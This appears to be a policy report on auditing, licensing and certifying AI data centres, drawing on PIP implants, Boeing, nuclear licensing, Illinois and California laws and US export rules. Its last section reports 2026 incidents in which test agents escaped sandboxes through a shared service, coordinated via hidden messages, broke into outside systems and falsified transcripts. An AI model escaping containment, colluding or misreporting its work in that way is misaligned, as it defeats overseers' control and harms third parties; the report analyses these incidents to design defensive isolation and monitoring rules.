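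Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to other industries. Repeating the readings worked because a second laboratory could sample the same chimney with the same instruments. A regulator could similarly recheck cable counts, firmware and the limit on outbound data in an AI data centre. Rechecking a judgement, such as whether a developer vets its staff well enough, would be much harder because two honest auditors might disagree.

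### The PIP breast implants

For about a decade, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. European law required PIP to hire a notified body, a private organisation that a government has designated to assess products. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which had to examine the design file and audit PIP's quality system. The law allowed TÜV Rheinland to make unannounced visits but did not require it to.

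TÜV Rheinland gave notice of its eight visits between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel beforehand. In that time the auditors never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Invoices would probably have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel. By the time French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

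PIP went bankrupt and its founder went to prison, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland, and courts disagreed about whether it was liable. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. It had to act only when it had evidence that something might be wrong, and whether it owed patients compensation depended on national law. Elisabeth Schmitt lost her case in Germany, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women.

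The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires a surprise audit at least once every five years. The case is a warning for any AI audit that mainly checks whether a company has a good security manual. An auditor should also look at records the company keeps for other reasons and would find awkward to falsify, such as electricity bills, invoices for network equipment and delivery notes for chips.

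### Boeing's employees as the regulator's deputies

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, lets some manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf, which gives it expertise it could not easily hire. At Boeing, an FAA office of about 45 people supervised about 1,500 employees who did this work.

Certifying the 737 MAX meant checking that its design met federal safety rules, including the flight-control software behind two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing first presented the software to the FAA as a small addition to an existing system. It then changed the design so that the software could move the tail about four times as far, and at low speeds. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not, and Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing it. By then,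 the FAA had delegated the software's safety assessment to Boeing.

The employees who acted for the FAA also worked under Boeing's managers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, cited in the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. This shows how weak their independence was, though it does not prove that pressure caused the error.

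In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Most of the money went to airlines, and $500 million went to the families of those killed. A jury acquitted the one Boeing pilot put on trial. Congress has since given the FAA power to approve or reject the individual employees and has limited what the agency may delegate when a safety-critical feature is new.

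An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate approvals to the company's staff, because the people who best understand a training cluster work for its owner. The SL5 draft already lets a company's security chief approve the building. Delegation may be reasonable for routine work that the regulator can sample later, such as recording serial numbers. It is a poor choice for new designs, where the regulator most needs to understand what it is approving.

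### What Illinois and California have enacted

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as similar to those of California and New York, except that only Illinois requires an independent audit. Illinois does not approve the auditors, however. California will approve auditors, but it does not require frontier developers to hire one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another one the next year, so an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the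 developer. The same conflict corrupted the old system in Gujarat.

The auditor must have access to all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but they make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's conclusions later.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the safety framework it wrote. The framework must cover certain subjects, including the protection of unreleased model weights, but the Act does not specify how strong that protection must be. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a developer had complied with its framework even if the framework was inadequate.

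The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act still allows redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and cybersecurity. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditor's report went to the regulator as well as the plant.

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that only the state attorney general would enforce the penalties, which could reach $3 million per violation. That maximum is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a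 half to train auditors.

California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, was quite different when first proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original bill as giving developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. More exactly, under the early text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier.

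The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops that protection. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive. By January 2028, a state agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending those that prove incompetent or biased. A designated organization may charge the developer market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the audit's result. Developers don't have to hire one, and without the legal protection they have much less reason to.

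AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, only those on it may sell or conduct audits needed for compliance with California law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not review their own work or discuss employment with the developer during the audit, and they must state what they could not examine. An earlier version also barred them from joining the developer within 12 months after an audit, but the enacted text does not. Auditors give their report to the audited company, and the law does not require them to send the state a copy.

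Registration is much weaker than accreditation. An applicant for registration describes its own methods, and the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. An accreditor normally examines an inspection body's competence and watches its inspectors at work. The agency could write the SB 813 criteria to come close to this, but it would need money to do so. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the register alone.

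### The White House accord and assurance levels

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies will have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law. It may still be useful if customers or investors begin to ask for the auditors' reports. But the word "auditor" is vague, and the work could range from two weeks of reading policies to a year of testing systems.

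Assurance levels are meant to show that difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four. The lowest is a time-limited audit that relies fairly heavily on what the company provides, and the highest is continuous checking designed to withstand deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues suggest the first level as a general baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because nobody can yet deliver the upper levels.

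As with Common Criteria, a high assurance level would not guarantee a secure system. But levels would help a legislature write a better law than the Illinois Act, which doesn't specify how deep the audit must go. A draft of California's SB 813 had one set of standards for legal compliance and another for developers that went well beyond compliance, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Those two tiers graded the AI system, whereas assurance levels grade the audit, and a buyer would want to know both grades. The enacted law includes neither the tiers nor assurance levels.

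### Could insurers inspect AI data centres?

Insurers already cover fires, power failures and broken chillers in data centres, and some send engineers to inspect the equipment. They could extend that role to model weights and deployment systems only if they had data on losses, and if those losses were small enough to pay and didn't all happen at once.

Loss data is scarce because a company has little reason to announce a theft, even if it notices one. The Illinois Act won't help much, because a developer must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, or leads to harm the Act counts as catastrophic. Cyber insurers have better data and have used it to set security requirements. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many began to require customers to use a second login factor, because they could see from their own claims how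 intruders were getting in.

Shared flaws are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and each has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year, and reserves of $210 million would be enough in all but about one year in a thousand. If one flaw makes all the customers suffer the loss in the same year, the average yearly payout is the same, but once in a hundred years the insurer owes $10 billion, so it would need almost 50 times the reserves while collecting the same premiums.

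The largest losses may also be too big for any insurer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks. The $1 billion in property damage mentioned in the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk is more than three times that amount. In November, the newspaper reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

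The American nuclear industry partly solves this problem by pooling the cost of large accidents. Reactor owners buy $500 million of private cover for each site and must all contribute if an accident costs more, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This limits insurers' losses to an amount they can price and gives each owner a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members, and several might have the same flaw.

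Munich Re, which owns Hartford Steam Boiler, has sold cover against poorly performing AI models since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to combine insurance and inspection, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard. These products mostly cover losses to businesses that use AI, so they give an insurer little reason to prevent harm to other people unless the law makes its customer pay for that harm. For now, insurers seem well suited to inspecting the building and perhaps ordinary security, but a regulator could not rely on them to protect the most valuable model weights.

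### A design checklist

| Choice | What to require | Why | Illinois and California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The regulator draws an auditor by lot from accredited bodies that have the right skills and no conflict | The developer can't shop for leniency | Developer chooses |
| Payment | Developers pay into a fund, which pays a fixed fee and the auditor's computing costs | Future work doesn't depend on pleasing the developer | Developer pays, but not by result |
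| Rotation | A new auditor every three years, and a year's wait before an auditor may join the developer | It limits friendships and job offers | No rotation; California bars job talks during an audit |
| Re-inspection | A second body repeats a random fifth of the checkable items without warning, and accuracy affects pay | False entries become risky | Not required |
| Liability | A negligent auditor owes compensation up to an insured limit, and the developer remains liable | Injured people don't depend on one bankrupt company | No private lawsuits under the Illinois Act; in California an audit is evidence only |
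| Publication | The auditor sends the full report to the regulator, which publishes a redacted copy with reasons | The developer can't hide a finding from the state | Illinois publishes through the developer, with redactions; California's report goes to the developer |

Rotation is the weakest measure on its own, since Gujarat had a three-year limit and still got false reports. The fund should cover computing costs because auditing AI may require extensive use of AI models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as those in the attack. METR still published findings uncomfortable for OpenAI, but a developer that supplies the tools for an audit could also withhold those tools.

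Developers could reasonably object to having auditors assigned by lot, because few auditors understand frontier AI and a poor match could waste months or expose secrets to someone who doesn't need them. The regulator could let a developer reject one auditor for a stated conflict of interest. The January export rule is a partial model, since it bars laboratories with a stake in the sale but still lets exporters choose the laboratory.

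Because there are so few developers, it would also be better to recheck a fifth of the items in every audit than to repeat a fifth of the audits. If only five companies need audits, repeating a fifth of them means repeating one a year, and an auditor who falsified one report every year would have about a 50 per cent chance of going undetected for three years. If an auditor falsified 10 of the 200 entries in a report, a second body that rechecked 40 entries at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry in the first year.

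## Deciding who needs a licence and on what conditions

Licensing lets a regulator close a data centre that breaks the code, whereas an auditor can only report the breach. The regulator first has to decide which companies need a licence, what the licence permits, what an applicant must show, and what would lead to suspension.

AI data centres need planning and environmental permits, like other large buildings, but no country appears to require a licence for them because of what the models inside might do. China licenses commercial data centre operators, but as telecommunications businesses. A British bill introduced in November 2025 would put security duties on most data centres of 1 megawatt or more. Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The closest thing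 to an AI licence is the American export licence, which controls who gets computing power but not how safely anyone builds or runs a site.

### What should trigger the duty

| Trigger | Example | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | Any accelerator above a set speed | The seller | Covers a university with eight chips |
| Total computing power | 12,000,000 TPP | An inspector who counts the chips | Owners can split a site |
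| Electrical power | 10 megawatts | The electricity company | Newer chips compute more per megawatt, and ordinary data centres use power too |
| Training operations | 10^26 for one model | Mostly the developer | Misses sites that only run finished models |
| Customer | A company with a Chinese parent | The seller, from ownership records | Resellers and shell companies |

The best trigger for requiring a licence depends on the harm that the licence should prevent. If the main concern is theft, a site's computing power is a poor guide, because a handful of drives can hold a valuable model. A safety regulator would do better to license any site that stores the weights of a model above some training threshold, however few chips the site has. It could add a second trigger for large clusters, whose owners could train such a model.

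The regulator also has to decide whom to license. In a rented data hall, the landlord controls physical access and the tenant controls the software, so licensing only one of them would leave no one responsible for the security rules that only the other can meet. Chip suppliers are easier to regulate because there are few of them, but they can't monitor security at a customer's site.

### How nuclear plants and boiler operators get their licences

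Nuclear regulators license both the plant and the people who run it. In March 2008, a company applied for a combined licence to build and operate two new reactors at the Vogtle power station in Georgia. Its application described the design, the site, the security and emergency plans, and the company's finances. NRC staff and a separate committee of reactor experts reviewed the application, and the commissioners held a hearing before issuing the licence in February 2012.

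The company still could not run the reactors. The licence listed hundreds of inspections and tests, each with a result the finished plant had to achieve. The company reported the results as it built, and NRC inspectors checked some of the work. The company could not load fuel into the first reactor until August 2022, when the NRC found that the reactor met every criterion.

An AI licence could copy this sequence. The regulator would approve the design and the list of tests before construction, and the operator could not load protected weights until the site passed those tests. Most of the evidence would come from the certificates, inspections and audits that the code already requires. The operator would also have to show that it can pay for security over the life of the site and that someone who can disconnect it is always on duty.

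Reactor operators need their own licences. Candidates take a medical examination, a written paper and a practical test that includes a simulator. The licence lasts six years. It covers only the plant it names, because an operator who knows one control room may not know another. Massachusetts gives boiler engineers a more portable licence, graded by plant size. A third-class engineer may take charge of boilers totalling up to 150 horsepower, and a first-class engineer may run any steam plant.

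AI data centres are closer to reactors in this respect, because large operators write much of their own management software. But there is no established examination for running one, so licensing every technician would be premature. A regulator could begin by licensing the few people who can approve a transfer of model weights, change the security controls or disconnect the site. Personal licences would let the regulator remove a careless manager without closing the data centre.

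Regulators can also suspend a licence even when the equipment is sound. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

Shutting down a data centre could harm hospitals or businesses that depend on it, so an AI regulator would need milder measures as well. If an operator missed a test, the regulator could forbid it to bring new model weights to the site. If inspectors found an undeclared cable, the operator might have to disconnect the weight enclave until they had traced it. Full suspension would be appropriate if an operator refused to let inspectors in or lost control of its management network. The licence should set out these measures so that nobody has to negotiate them during an emergency.

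### The January 2025 diffusion rule

The closest that the United States came to making site security a condition of getting chips was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. (A closed model is one whose weights the developer doesn't publish.)

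Companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners could get chips fairly freely, while those from arms-embargoed countries could expect a refusal. Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to the rationing used by the Allied Powers in the First World War.

Companies could avoid applying for a licence for each shipment by getting one of two data-centre authorisations. A universal authorisation let a company from the United States or an allied country build in most of the world, as long as it told the government 180 days before sending chips to a new site. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the holder had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and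 allied countries. It could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country, and American companies also had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

A national authorisation let a foreign company build in one named country. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, it gave the company access to more than six times the computing power that the whole country could otherwise import.

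To get either authorisation, a company had to certify that it met baseline security obligations. If one company owned the chips and another operated them under a universal authorisation, the operator needed its own authorisation. Closed weights exported under the exception for allies also had to stay in a facility that met the obligations. The government could therefore offer chips only to those who accepted its security rules, and did not need the power to inspect every facility worldwide.

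Nobody knows whether this would have worked. Companies were supposed to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025 and with the security obligations from 15 January 2026. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, along with the data-centre authorisations and the control on model weights.

### The November 2026 rule

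Export licensing continued without the security obligations. Under the January 2026 rule on chips for China (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter must show that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume it ships to American customers, and that the sales will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The recipient must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. None of these conditions covers physical security or the protection of model weights.

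A much broader rule on remote use took effect on 19 November. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but they had apparently been able to rent time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose rapidly up the list of chip importers.

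A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Officials review applications case by case.

An operator can't avoid the limit just by spreading the work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau adds together sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the only link between them is digital.

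A chip supplier must find out how a data centre customer screens its users, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers a customer in an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

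The duty to get a licence can arise years after delivery. If a data centre begins to provide restricted companies with more than the permitted amount, the Bureau treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the present owner had no part in the original shipment. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau can enforce this by stopping further deliveries of chips, though it can't easily close a data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

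*Five more countries.* Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the intended use, because the Bureau thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the five countries, recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. These include the parties, product, quantity and TPP, according to another National Law Review article (2026). The reports could become a useful part of a chip register.

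*Exemptions.* Chips used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this by giving such operators only 90 days before they need a licence. Data centres in the United States are also outside the rule, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company that could no longer rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia might therefore rent them in Texas without breaching this rule.

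Under this rule, a foreign data centre with poor physical security and no restricted customers could get its chips without showing any security plan, while a very secure one with a large Chinese customer would need a licence. The Bureau has created some provisions that a safety licence would also need, such as customer checks, a rule for adding up sites and a duty that continues after delivery, but it uses them for a different purpose.

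### Doubts about the legal basis

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Bureau has authority for every part of the rule. American export law covers goods, software and technology sent abroad. In earlier guidance, the Bureau had advised that a company providing only computing capacity was outside its regulations, because it sent none of these things to the user. The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it.

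The Bureau's answer depends partly on treating a new use of an installed chip as a transfer of the chip. The Bureau also claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company was the buyer or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review says many companies in the region may be surprised to learn that the arrangement was always illegal.

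A court challenge would be harder than these doubts suggest, because Congress exempted the Bureau's export decisions from the usual law on court review of agency decisions. A company would probably have to argue that the Bureau had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or wait to defend itself in an enforcement case. To avoid similar uncertainty, a regulator that wants a future safety licence to govern how people use chips after installation should get explicit power from the legislature before it writes the rule.

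### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes 758 to exceed the threshold. National Law Review puts the equivalent at 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 B300s. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 758 would draw about 0.76 megawatts. In its May 2025 guidance, the Bureau had directed suppliers' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 13 times as many H100s.

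The time a training run takes is its number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieves. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 990 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent of peak, which is fairly typical for a large run, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second.

| Size of training run | Time on 758 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
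|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 39 days | 325 |
| 10^25 operations | 1 year and 3 weeks | 3,250 |
| 10^26 operations | 10.6 years | 32,500 |

Using 8-bit arithmetic might cut the last of these times to about five years. So a company that stayed at the threshold could not train a model requiring 10^26 operations in any useful time. It could still train a much smaller model, adapt an existing one, or run a finished one for many users.

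The low threshold makes more sense as a defence against companies splitting their computing across data centres. A company that rented just under the limit from each of 43 unrelated data centres would have enough chips for 10^26 operations in 90 days. Joining them in one run would be slow and difficult, and might make them count as linked sites. But each data centre's operator would see only its own share and might not know about the other rentals.

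TPP is also an imperfect measure of training speed, because it is calculated at whichever bit length gives a chip its highest score. For the B300, that is 4 bits. At 16 bits, 223 B300s have about two-thirds the speed of 758 H100s, although the two groups have the same total TPP. A regulator concerned with training would need to measure speed using the arithmetic developers use for training, and update the measure when their methods change.

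### Staying just below the limit

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just under it. The federal Clean Air Act, for example, requires a stricter permit for most new plants that could emit 250 tons or more of certain pollutants a year. In Texas, developers of data centres with their own gas generators have submitted emission estimates just below permit limits. Those estimates may be legitimate, since a developer can legally choose cleaner turbines or accept a limit on running hours to stay out of the stricter programme. But the estimates depend on the developer's own assumptions, made before the plant exists, about how often the turbines will run.

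Chip makers have responded to thresholds in the same way. American export rules of October 2022 restricted fast chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. A year later the Bureau dropped the data-exchange test and relied on measures of computing performance instead.

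Owners can also avoid needing a licence by dividing a site. If each building with more than 12 million TPP needed a licence, an owner with 3,000 H100s could put 750 in each of four buildings, at about 11.9 million TPP per building. Under an aggregation rule, which specifies what to count together, the regulator would count all four buildings as a total of 47.5 million TPP.

Air-pollution law shows how a rule's wording can determine whom it covers. The Environmental Protection Agency counts equipment as one source only if it belongs to the same industrial group, stands on adjoining land and is under common control. A developer can avoid this by changing any one of these conditions, perhaps by having a separate company own the generators. In 2018 the agency made this easier by narrowing its definition of control.

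An AI regulator could count sites together if they have any one of several links, such as a common owner, a shared training network or a common customer. This would catch more operators who split their compute between sites to avoid needing a licence, but also some landlords whose tenants are unrelated. Those landlords could apply for an exemption by showing that their sites are separate, which is easier than having the regulator find out that sites are connected.

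Thresholds that restart every year also let buyers acquire twice the limit within weeks. The diffusion rule would have let a buyer import 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a licence, so a buyer could have ordered that amount in December and again in January, for a total of about 3,400 chips. A limit on the total installed at any time avoids this. It is also easier to check than an estimate of future emissions or training operations, because an inspector can count the chips and look up their TPP.

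### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposes licensing as one way to enforce safety standards for the most capable models. It points out that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and that a model can spread widely once it is available. For data centres, the argument for licensing is strongest when the risk is theft, because a court can fine an operator whose weights have been stolen, but nobody can recall the copies. The Illinois audits happen once a year, whereas a licence lets the regulator stop an unsafe site before any weights arrive.

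Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) called for licences for both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft owns many such data centres, so it knows the subject well, but it could also benefit if smaller rivals struggled to get a licence.

Licensing is more practical for large AI clusters than for most software because nearly all of them need chips from a few companies. A regulator would miss some clusters if it had to find them all itself, but it could require those companies to get a site licence number from the buyer before delivering chips. This wouldn't help with chips already installed or chips that a buyer later resells.

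### The case against it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that training costs are falling too quickly for licensing to restrict capable models to a few organisations. They also warn that licensing would concentrate the market, so many products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. That would increase the common-cause risk that a safety code is supposed to reduce.

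The November threshold offers a simple test of the efficiency argument. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years. The 758 H100s that now need more than ten years to produce it would then need less than six months. The paper's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so they could need anything from under a month to almost two years. Past gains may not continue, and some may be available only in very large runs.

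This is a serious objection to any fixed limit meant to keep an ability out of reach. It matters less for a licence that protects particular weights, since a model worth stealing needs strong security however little computation went into training it. The regulator would still need to review the licensing trigger regularly, and could base it on the developer's own findings about what a model can do as well as the number of operations.

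Licensing also takes money and time, and the best evidence comes from other industries. NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, reports spending more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application for design approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certified the design about six years after NuScale applied. By then, NuScale wanted to build a more powerful version, which needed another approval.

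Regulation explains only part of the high cost of nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers caused more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but only partly because of safety rules.

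*Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Ariel Dora Stern, 2017) provides cleaner evidence on delay. The first company to seek American approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited about 7 months, or 34 per cent, longer than the second. The gap probably arose because regulators were still working out how to judge the device. An AI regulator would also be learning how to judge its first few applicants, so they might reasonably ask for lower fees or help from its staff.

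Licensing staff also has drawbacks. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, 2023) compared jobs that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages but reduced employment, and on average workers and consumers lost about 12 per cent of the value that the occupation created. The jobs studied seldom involve disasters, so the result is a reason to license only a few data-centre posts rather than none.

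The effect on competition depends heavily on the threshold. If an application costs $10 million, it would add almost half to the chip costs of an owner of 758 H200s, bought for about $27,000 each, but only a little over 1 per cent to those of an owner of 32,500. Delay would affect both owners in proportion to their spending. If chips lose their value over four years, a year's wait would cost either owner a quarter of what it paid for them.

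Large firms may welcome an expensive licence. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. AI companies would have plenty of opportunity to shape a licence, since they employ most of the experts. Lower fees for small sites would help, and so would published reasons for each refusal. But a small company with very dangerous model weights should not get weaker security rules just because it is small.

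Relocation is also a real risk, as the growth of Southeast Asian data centres serving Chinese customers shows. An owner who disliked one country's site licence could build in a neighbouring country. A country that controls the supply of chips can attach conditions to them wherever they go, as the diffusion rule would have done, but other governments may resent this and buyers may look for other suppliers. A country without that control would need to agree on common rules with its neighbours.

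These costs are a reason to license only the sites with the most valuable weights and the largest clusters, and to let everyone else simply register. The regulator should also have a deadline for its decisions. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, which would still be a long time in the life of an AI chip. The regulator could do most of the review while the owner puts up the building, so that only the final tests remain when the chips arrive.

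## Certifying deployment systems that change after approval

A licence certifies a data centre as it was on the day it passed its tests. An owner may leave a boiler unaltered for years after approval, but the company running a deployment system might update its software several times a week, connect it to new tools and replace the model every few months. Cancelling the approval after every change would mean the licence was almost never in force, but if no change cancelled it, the licence would soon cover a system that no longer exists.

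Many of these changes involve agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An agent can do more damage if it is given more tools or a more capable model.

### What a certificate could cover

Six parts of a deployment system could have requirements that an inspector can test:

- *Isolation.* Each agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment that should keep its actions away from other systems and other agents. The inspector tries to get out from the inside.
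- *Outbound access.* The operator lists the outside addresses that agents may reach, and the inspector checks that they can't reach any others.
- *Access to weights.* Only named staff and programs can read the model's files.
- *Logging.* Records of what agents do go to storage that neither the agents nor their supervisors can alter.
- *Monitoring.* The inspector stages some forbidden actions and counts how many the operator notices, and how quickly.
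- *Shutdown.* Staff can stop every agent within a stated time, by a route that the agents can't block.

A certificate for these six would mean that if an agent tried to break into a hospital's computers, the attempt should fail, appear in the log and be reported to a member of staff within, say, ten minutes. It would not cover what the model will try to do, because a technical code is poorly able to govern behaviour.

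In practice the two overlap, because the strength of a barrier depends partly on what is trying to get through it.

### What the 2026 incidents would have required

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, without many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could fetch software from a shared internal service that had its own internet connection, and they used that service to leave each other messages and reach outside systems.

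In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI describes attempts to look up answers as a main cause, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored, so an isolation rule has to work whichever explanation is right.

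An inspector could have found some of the causes without knowing anything about the model. A network diagram would have shown that supposedly separate sandboxes shared a service with a route to the internet. The monitoring software that OpenAI used on much of its other work was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not check that estimate. One team had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, yet the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board.

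Other causes were much harder to foresee. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in the shared service, which a checklist of published flaws would not have included. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out.

Anthropic's incidents look more like ordinary mistakes. The company disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. An inspector could require a check that the test network can't reach real systems before each run.

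An isolation code that took account of these incidents would need at least five clauses:

- The code applies to training and testing environments as well as public services.
- Any service that two sandboxes share is part of the boundary and has to pass the same tests.
- The operator keeps logs where agents can't reach them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.
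- A second barrier keeps working when the sandbox fails.
- Work stops if staff can't explain a serious alert within a set time. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

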